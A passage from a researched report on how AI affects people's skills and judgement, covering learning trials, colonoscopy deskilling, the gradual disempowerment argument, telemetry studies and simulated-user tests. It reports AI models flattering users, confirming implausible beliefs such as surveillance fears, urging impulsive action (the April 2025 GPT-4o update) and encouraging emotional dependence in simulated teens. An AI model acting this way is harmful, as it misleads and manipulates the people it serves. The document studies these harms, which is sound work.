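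Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on a later test, KQED reports. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have concluded that both chatbots worked well. The students with the ordinary chatbot had learned less mathematics than their classmates without AI, rather than losing skills they already had.

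Experienced adults can also learn less about something new when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research. The largest gap was on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

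The effect size was 0.74, but with only 26 people per group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions to see how people had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
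| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. This suggests that the harm comes from skipping the thinking, but the groups were tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, and those curious enough to ask how Trio works might have learned more anyway.

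The trial did not find that AI users were slower, though some readers took it as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The software engineer Sean Goedecke questions that reading in *How does AI impact skill formation?* Participants were also told to finish as fast as possible and were tested straight afterwards, so the trial can't show whether a programmer who kept using Trio for months would catch up.

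A larger set of experiments shows how much such an effect can depend on the design. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5 for about ten minutes, then took the AI away. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 73%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%), although skipping gained them nothing.

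But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and few people score that low when an AI supplies the answers. This removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so fewer people who were bad at fractions remained in the control group. In a second experiment with 585 people, Liu and colleagues used a test given before the practice to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

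In the second experiment, most of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The few who did not use the AI solved 89%, well above the control group, which suggests the groups differed in more than how they used it. Ten minutes is also too short a time for people to forget fractions. The AI group had less practice just before the test, and they may have been unwilling to work hard at something a machine had just been doing for them.

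AI can also build a skill when the learner does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, which is larger than the harm in any of these experiments.

In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for strong causal evidence among 1,686 papers on AI in education and found it in 52. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In two recent US studies, college students who learned unfamiliar material with ordinary chatbots did better on later tests taken without AI, the opposite of the Turkish result. This may be because they used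 the chatbots to understand the material, though Walker and colleagues caution that the studies also differ in students, tasks and tools.

Some of the gains lasted between three days and a week. The review found no evidence on whether they last much longer, so it is not yet known how a whole education with AI affects people.

### Whether experienced doctors lose a skill

The main evidence that people can lose a skill they already had comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. After that, the tool was on or off depending on the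 date of the examination.

The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

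Other things besides AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, and the doctors were busier. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. In both periods, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, so they could not check whether examinations had become more hurried.

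The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually high rate is often partly luck.

In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before the tool arrived. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about 8 percentage points. So either the doctors had become worse by more than the AI could make up for, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, but the change in patients makes the second plausible.

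The doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had not stopped practising. If the effect is real, it may be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as deciding which growths matter. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

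A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool, and counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
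| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from before to after. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, because the confidence interval for their odds ratio goes down only to 0.76, and the Polish estimate was 0.69. But AI did not help these doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but they were also gaining experience over the years of the trial, which could hide a loss.

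The measurements also differed in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that can turn off the tool for a few months, but not one whose tool fails during an examination.

Doctors who learn with AI from the start could fare differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in their later independent work, but the study included only six doctors.

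### How dependence becomes hard to reverse

Giving up AI can be fairly easy for an individual. The ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues paid to stop for two weeks were still using it less two weeks later. An institution can also turn off its AI quickly, but it may then have nobody left to do the work.

Suppose specialists take ten years to train and then work for 30 years. If the profession closes its training programme because AI does the work well, a third of the specialists will retire within ten years. If it then reopens the programme, another third will retire before the first new specialists are ready. Those who remain must do the work, teach the trainees, and remember procedures they may not have used for 20 years.

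Employers can cause a shortage of experienced workers without intending to. Training a beginner costs money now, while the benefit comes later and may go to a competitor that hires the person away. Each firm can therefore save money by cutting junior jobs and still expect to hire experienced people, but if every firm does this, too few beginners will gain the experience that firms want to hire.

Surveys show that AI use is widespread but provide much less evidence about dependence. In a representative 2025 RAND survey in the US, 54% of middle and high school students used AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 86.9% used AI to generate code. Of the respondents, 73.7% named over-dependence as a challenge and 64.2% named loss of skills, though people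 can name a challenge without having experienced it. Only 44.5% mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code.

These figures come from single surveys, so they do not show a trend. Repeated surveys of use, such as Folk and Dunn's, can miss growing dependence, because someone whose use stays constant can still become less able to manage without AI. A panel study of dependence would have to test the same workers each year on the same kind of task without AI.

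Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals detect the problem by measuring performance separately with and without AI, and by scheduling regular work with the AI turned off. Other institutions could track similar indicators.

| Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Quality of work without AI | It falls while quality with AI stays the same |
| Time to resume work by hand in an unannounced drill | It grows from year to year |
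| Errors deliberately planted in AI output | Reviewers catch fewer of them |
| Staff who have recently done the whole task themselves | There are too few to cover a shift |
| Trainees | There are fewer than the number of experts about to retire |

An institution that measures only its output would miss all of these, because output can keep rising until the day the AI fails.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

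*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) takes this concern much further, arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its own institutions without any AI system seizing power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
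3. Competition pushes companies and states to make the switch, because those that refuse fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people lose the leverage that comes from being able to strike, stop buying or refuse orders.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. For example, companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
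6. Eventually people are too weak to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

The paper compares its scenario with an earlier one by Critch and Russell, in which companies automate to act faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business because it was slow, even if its decisions were better.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for leaving out the mechanisms that would produce the outcome, and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks more plausible after the progress of 2026, but the criticism about mechanisms is harder to dismiss, especially for the fourth step. Governments serve pensioners, who mostly do not work, because pensioners vote. If elections still decide who governs, people who lose their jobs could keep their political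 power.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections bind a government partly because officials and soldiers may refuse to serve one that ignores the result. A government whose administration and army ran on AI would not face that risk. Whether elections could still bind it would depend largely on whether people could build AI systems that also refuse, and on who controls those systems.

The experiments on skills do not test this argument, because a lower quiz score after an hour of programming is barely relevant to whether governments will still need their citizens. Skill loss matters to the argument mainly at the last step, because people who can no longer run a power grid or a hospital cannot credibly threaten to take it back. Studies of chat records use "disempowerment" more narrowly, for effects on individual users' judgement.

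### Looking for evidence without an untouched society

No trial can settle how AI affects a society as a whole, because there is no comparable society untouched by AI. Researchers could not assign countries to adopt or avoid AI for 30 years, and a country that avoided it would still trade and compete with countries that used it. Even in small studies, it is hard to keep a control group from using AI. In an early pilot for the study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

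If using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit, because AI has also affected the control group. In the Polish study, the tool looks useful if you compare the 25.3% rate with AI to the 22.4% rate without it, but both are below the 28.4% rate from before AI was introduced.

Researchers can get partial answers when people start using AI at different times. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are the average exam scores of students before and after they start using AI, and B₁ and B₂ are the scores of students who have not started yet, at the same two times. The estimated effect is

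(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁).

If the first group falls from 70 to 60 and the second from 70 to 68, the estimate is −8 points. The second group's change shows what would have happened to the first without AI, provided that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

The news site The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 students that used this design. Six months after students first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on university entrance exams fell by 18% to 24%, but the full drop took about two years to appear, so a one-term study would have missed most of it.

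These very large effects rest on a strong assumption. A student who is losing interest in school might start using AI and also begin to do worse, and the method would attribute the decline to AI. Students also self-reported when they had started using it. Measuring an effect after two years requires students who still have not started by then, and as AI spreads, such students become rare and probably unusual.

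Walker and colleagues describe a study that avoids some of these problems by comparing different kinds of mathematics problem. Text problems are easier to enter into a chatbot than problems with graphs. After ChatGPT's release, students on an online learning platform spent less time practising text problems than graph problems, and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. A general decline in motivation would probably have affected both kinds, so it is a less likely explanation. However, if students moved some of their effort to graph problems, the comparison would overstate the harm.

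Neither design can detect a change that affects everyone. If universities made their exams easier because so many applicants used AI, scores would rise for users and non-users alike, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the change. Most of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear would affect everyone in this way.

Outages test more directly how well organisations can work without AI. When a service fails without warning, researchers can compare error rates and delays between organisations that depend on it and those that do not. But most outages are short, so an office that can postpone work for a few hours may show no effect even if it could not cope for a month. An outage can also exaggerate the effect of losing the service permanently, because people have no time to reorganise.

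Bans last longer, so they can show whether people regain their skills. A researcher could follow schools on both sides of a border when only one side bans chatbots. But governments don't choose where to ban AI at random, and a school that bans it may change its teaching and exams at the same time. Many students would also keep using chatbots at home, so the ban would have a smaller effect than a real absence of AI. A ban can show how much of the change is still reversible, but it comes too late to show what people would be like if they had never used AI.

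## What records of real use reveal and what they hide

Outages and bans are rare, but chatbot companies record ordinary use every day. These records, called deployment telemetry, cover far more people than any trial and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have shown. OpenAI reported in 2026 that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed.

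Most published analyses of usage records count conversations or average over everyone who used the service in a given month, so they can't show whether any particular person changed over months of use.

### How a company turns conversations into statistics

Clio is Anthropic's system for analysing conversations without having employees read them. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps.

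1. The system draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A language model answers fixed questions about each one, such as what the user wanted help with, and leaves out identifying details.
3. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

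Tamkin and colleagues estimated that their system could analyze 100,000 conversations for $48.81. They also tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it identified the right category for 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Judging whether a conversation was harmful is harder than identifying its topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the model's descriptions tend to exaggerate problems. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will report a fault in every one. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two clustering runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a cluster that grows from March to April may not reflect a change in use. Anthropic therefore recommends counting with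 fixed categories and using clusters only to illustrate what each category contains.

The privacy protections can hide rare harms too. If a harm occurs in 1 in 6,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 should contain about 42 cases. If the system discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, these cases will disappear or merge into a cluster about something else.

Nor do the protections come with a guarantee. As Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, aggregated summaries of artificial medical chats could still leak private details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built an alternative that satisfies a mathematical standard called differential privacy. If x and x′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, M is the method of analysis and E is any set of possible results, then

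Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, adding your conversation could raise the chance of any particular published result from 1% to at most about 1.1%. The method achieves this by adding random noise to the clusters and keyword counts, then writing each summary from the keywords alone. The noise matters most in small groups, so this method also makes rare harms harder to see.

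The differential privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it weakens for people who have many. For someone with 100 conversations, the factor e^ε becomes e^(100ε). When ε is 0.1, that is about 22,000, which offers practically no protection. A study that followed people for months would have to add much more noise to protect each person as well as the guarantee protects a single conversation.

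### Conversations that could disempower users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's system to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to believe something false, adopt value judgements that are not really their own, or let the AI make decisions that conflict with their values. This is narrower than the gradual disempowerment of whole societies.

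Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations in which distortion was hardly possible, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. In severe cases of distorted belief, Claude had typically confirmed an implausible idea, for example by telling users that ordinary coincidences proved they were under surveillance.

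Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs every day. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development.

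Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a chat record seldom shows what happened next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

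The researchers also rated every conversation separately. One long conversation in which a user asks Claude to make fifty decisions could get the highest rating for handing over decisions, but if the user started a new conversation for each decision, each one might look mild. The records also can't show whether someone who asked for advice once in March was asking every day by September. This is partly deliberate. Anthropic promises that the system never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, and each study draws its own random sample.

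### Why most alarms can be false

The figure of 1 in 1,300 is the rate at which a model flagged conversations, which may differ from the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,300, and a classifier flags 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). Among 1.3 million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 real cases and 1,299 harmless conversations. Only 900 of the 2,199 flagged conversations, about 41%, would be real cases, and the flagged rate would be about 1 in 590, more than twice the true rate.

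Screening conversations with Haiku first helps with this problem. If Haiku removes about 93% of conversations without losing any real cases, the main classifier can raise false alarms only on the remaining 7%. With the same specificity, it would raise about 95 false alarms, and 90% of its alarms would be correct. But the remaining conversations are the hardest to judge, so its specificity is probably lower there. Haiku also loses some real cases. In a check on 5,000 conversations, it removed 12% of those that Opus rated as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

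The validation of Opus was too small to measure its specificity at this level. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". To be 95% confident that false alarms occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, researchers would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no false alarms. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

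OpenAI faces the same difficulty in the estimates for sensitive conversations that it published in October 2025. The table also breaks down the 65% to 80% drop, from the August version of GPT-5 to an updated one, in replies that fell short of the company's standards.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Fewer replies that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
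| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

The percentages for users are higher because one person sends many messages, most of them about other things. The two columns for suicide also use different definitions. OpenAI counted users only if they explicitly indicated possible planning or intent, but counted messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts as well. The announcement does not give the detectors' sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot correct the rates for false alarms. Even clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

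A weekly rate also does not show how long anyone's problem lasts. A rate of 0.15% every week for a year could mean that the same 0.15% of users showed signs of strong attachment throughout, which would suggest lasting dependence. It could also come from different people each week, adding up to 7.8% of users (52 × 0.15%), which would suggest that many people go through a bad week.

### Why a trend may not mean that anyone changed

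Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of these rated conversations to look further back. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most clearly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The researchers could not establish why the rate rose. Conversations about risky subjects such as relationships became more common, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest increase, but if the new models alone were responsible, the rate would probably have jumped at their release instead of rising over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in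 Claude.

People may also have changed which conversations they rated. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 600 are complaints about basic errors, and 20 of the others are disempowering, which is 2% of the total. If a better model halves the number of complaints about errors, the total falls to 700, and the same 20 disempowering conversations make up 2.9%. The measured rate rises by more than 40% because Claude makes fewer basic errors.

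Researchers could separate some of these explanations. Giving the old and new models the same user messages would show whether the model had changed. To find out whether users had changed, researchers would need to compare the same people's conversations in both years.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) made that kind of comparison with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 users from April to September 2024, identifying them by anonymous codes linked to their accounts and browsers. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most of the users would be new. For comparison, they sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from everyone who had started using it in that period.

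In the daily samples, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Users' sentences became about 1.5 times as long. These changes could mean that people were learning to use AI for harder tasks.

The individual histories do not support this. Over a user's own history, sentences became only 6% to 10% longer, and population trends were generally about three times as large as the changes within users. Some population trends went in the opposite direction from the changes within users. For example, the average conversation got longer in the daily samples, but moderately active users' conversations got shorter. The population trends arose mainly because people who joined later already behaved differently when they arrived.

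Researchers can calculate the size of such a composition effect. Suppose a service has 100 users in April, and 10% of each person's requests are complex. By September, 100 more people have joined, and 30% of their requests are complex. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the average has doubled from 10% to 20%, although nobody has changed. In general, if group i makes up a share wᵢ of users and has an average of aᵢ, the change in the overall average is

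ΔA = Σ w̄ᵢ Δaᵢ + Σ āᵢ Δwᵢ,

where a bar marks the mean of the values at the two dates and Δ marks the change between them. The first sum is the change within groups and the second is the composition effect. Here the first sum is zero, because neither group changed. The original users' share falls by half and the newcomers' share rises by half, so the second sum is 10 × (−0.5) + 30 × 0.5 = 10 points, the entire increase.

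Changes in who uses a product can also hide a harm. If 100 users each go from 10 messages a day to 14 while 100 newcomers each send 6, the average is still 10. A company looking only at the average would see no trend, even though its original users had all become more attached to the product.

The Copilot study also found that people who used Copilot on at least 26 days wrote more complex messages and brought it more professional work than occasional users did, but these differences were already present when they started. If heavy users of a chatbot seem lonelier or more dependent than light users, they may likewise have been so from the beginning, and heavy use may not be the cause.

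Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure loneliness, dependence or beliefs, so their results do not show that these stay stable. Opposite changes in different people's behaviour would also cancel out in the averages. Individual Copilot users brought 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject to the chatbot as their histories went on, which suggests that they settled into habits. An assistant that encouraged a bad habit early on might therefore have a lasting effect.

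### When users approve of the wrong thing

Companies also use telemetry to decide which model to release, and user ratings are among the easiest records to count. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, but this is partly true by definition because the classifier treated expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

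These results do not prove that people prefer to be misled, because only some users rate their conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Its scores neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies. This is less alarming than the users' ratings, but it also means that ordinary preference training may not remove the problem.

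Users' approval can be misleading, as OpenAI learned after it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

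Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the existing version. These users seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive data from users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began to restore the previous version on Monday.

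In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer A/B test might have helped, since participants in the four-week British trial gradually lost much of their initial preference for a warm, relationship-seeking model. But in the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, people continued to find the sycophantic assistant more helpful. If ChatGPT's users had responded the same way, the update would also have passed a three-week test.

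The update was sycophantic from its first reply, so the problem did not develop through a slow change in the model. A direct test for sycophancy could have found it before release, and OpenAI later said it was adding such tests to its release process. Telemetry is more useful for showing whether a problem occurs in practice than for judging whether a model is good for people based on their approval alone.

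### Who can study the records

Most researchers outside the companies cannot use such records, so many rely on public collections of chats. The best-known is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT models on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, in exchange for permission to publish users' chats. The offer attracted an unusual group of users. Even among people who used it on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among similarly occasional Copilot users. WildChat's users most closely resemble Copilot's most active ones. Many of the later entries are also automated requests that repeat the same template.

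When outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, Anthropic found that it contains more casual and creative use than conversations on Claude. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when the researchers applied them to Claude. The ordinary user therefore differs from product to product, and no single public collection can represent them all. WildChat is also poorly suited to studying slow effects because it identifies people only by a coded internet address. A household may share one address, and one person may use several. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also avoid the subjects that matter most for safety.

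Data donation gives researchers longer histories. Users download their own conversations and share them, as people did with the 19 logs of delusional spirals. Mitchell and colleagues note that systems for donating anonymised chats are becoming more common. Researchers can also survey donors and compare what someone wrote in March with how lonely that person felt in September. In the European Union, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so donation does not depend entirely on the company's goodwill. But donors choose to take part, and they may delete their most embarrassing conversations first. Their chats can also contain private information about friends and partners who did not agree to be studied.

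In 2026 Anthropic tried letting outsiders design their own analyses. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each wrote questions for a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They saw only the aggregated answers, and Anthropic could not block findings for being unflattering. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But each team received a single sample from a short period, so none could follow a user over time. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy protections before supporting studies that follow users this way.

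The Copilot study suggests a compromise. Microsoft's researchers used anonymous codes to link each user's conversations inside the company and published only averages over more than 200 users. An outside team could submit its questions to a similar system and learn how much the same people had changed without seeing anyone's messages. The company would still have to store linked histories for months, which would make a data breach more harmful.

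Companies grant this kind of access voluntarily and can end it. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This provision applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a popular chatbot is not automatically covered.

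Reporting rules require companies to disclose certain figures even if no researcher asks for them. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could double because more users were in crisis, because the chatbot had more users overall, or because its crisis detector became more sensitive. To tell these apart, the state would also need to know how many people used each chatbot and how often its detector was wrong.

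## How simulated users compress months into hours, and how far to trust them

Records of real use come too late to protect the first users of a new model, and researchers can't expose a lonely teenager to a risky chatbot to see what happens. Simulated users avoid both problems. Because a language model writes the user's messages, testers can run a month of daily conversations in hours, before release, and repeat the month with a different chatbot. But it is hard to know whether what happens to a simulated person would also happen to a real one.

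### One simulated week

Shen and colleagues built one of the most detailed simulators, TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), to study the risks of AI companions for users aged 3 to 29. It combines a persona, a psychological state that changes daily, an event generator, a memory of earlier days, the chatbot under test and a model judge. For example, testers could use it to study whether a companion chatbot would draw Ella, a simulated lonely 16-year-old, away from other people.

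Ella's persona is a written description of her background, her beliefs, her way of speaking and how she becomes attached to others. Her state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for loneliness and 0.4 for craving closeness.

On Monday, a language model drafts three possible scenes from a library of templates. Ella's friends might leave her out of a party, she might argue with her mother, or she might have an ordinary maths test. Some templates probe for the risk and others describe everyday life, so that the month is not one continuous trap. To choose between the scenes, the program gives each one a speed:

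v = 0.5 + 1.5(e − r)

Here e is how well the scene matches Ella's feelings and r is how strongly caution holds her back. If e is 0.8 and r is 0.2, the speed is 1.4. If e is 0.4 and r is 0.5, it is 0.35. The scenes then race with some random noise, and the winner is what happens that day. About half the time the speeds are random instead, which adds some events unrelated to Ella's mood.

Another model turns Ella's numbers into private thoughts. A separate model, the actor, reads those thoughts but not the numbers and writes Ella's messages to the chatbot. The conversation lasts up to seven turns.

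On Monday night, one model summarises the conversation without guessing at anyone's feelings, and another raises or lowers each of Ella's numbers by up to 0.2. If the chatbot told Ella that it understands her better than her friends do, her craving for closeness might rise from 0.4 to 0.6. On Tuesday, the actor, the scene writer and the chatbot all receive the three stored memories most relevant to the new scene. Ella's thoughts and messages are needier than before. Two more days like Monday would raise the craving to its maximum of 1.

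Later, the judge scores each day's conversation from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If Friday gets a 0 or a 1, the judge looks for the earlier reply that started the trouble. It might choose Monday's remark about Ella's friends and lower Monday's score from 3 to 2.

The limit of 0.2 a day determines how fast Ella can change. She could go from no craving to the maximum in five days, but with a limit of 0.02 this would take at least 50 days. Shen and colleagues set the limit to prevent implausibly sudden changes, and they cite no measurements of real teenagers to support the value they chose. The simulator can therefore suggest what might happen to someone like Ella, but not how many real days it would take.

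### What the TSJ study found

Shen and colleagues tested six models on 24 risk dimensions, which cover six kinds of risk in each of four age groups. For every dimension they used three personas, one each with high, moderate and low vulnerability. This gave 432 trials of 30 days each, or 12,960 simulated days.

On average, the models handled explicit dangers better than they handled their own role in the user's life. They scored above 3.1 for behavioural safety, but 2.78 for emotional dependence and 2.64 for cognitive trust, which covers problems such as treating the chatbot as an authority. They scored lowest for encouraging young adults to be independent (1.92) and helping them connect with other people (2.06).

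When simulated adolescents tested the limits of intimacy with the chatbot, all six models did worst with the moderately vulnerable persona. Open distress may trigger safeguards that hints of distress do not. A developer can use this result without believing Ella is realistic, because anyone can read the chatbot's replies and judge whether they are acceptable. The scores also have some support from three experts, who agreed well with the judge on a sample of 100 conversations (a weighted kappa of 0.79).

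Comparisons between age groups are less reliable because different models played different groups. GPT-4o played the youngest and oldest groups, Qwen-Max played children aged 7 to 13, and Llama 4 Maverick played adolescents. A difference in results between adolescents and young adults could come from using Llama for one group and GPT-4o for the other.

Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that it takes about 20 simulated days, or 140 turns, to get a stable estimate of the risk. These conclusions depend on an unusual measure.

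### How the curve can fall without any drift

For each trial, Shen and colleagues calculate a running mean of the daily scores and check whether it is still at least as high as the score on the first day. If sᵢ,ₜ is the score of trial i on day t and there are N trials, the percentage that pass is

Rₜ = (100/N) × the number of trials with (sᵢ,₁ + … + sᵢ,ₜ)/t ≥ sᵢ,₁.

Every trial passes on day 1 because the running mean equals the first score. The researchers also summarise the curve by its average height over the 30 days, which they call the area under the longitudinal curve.

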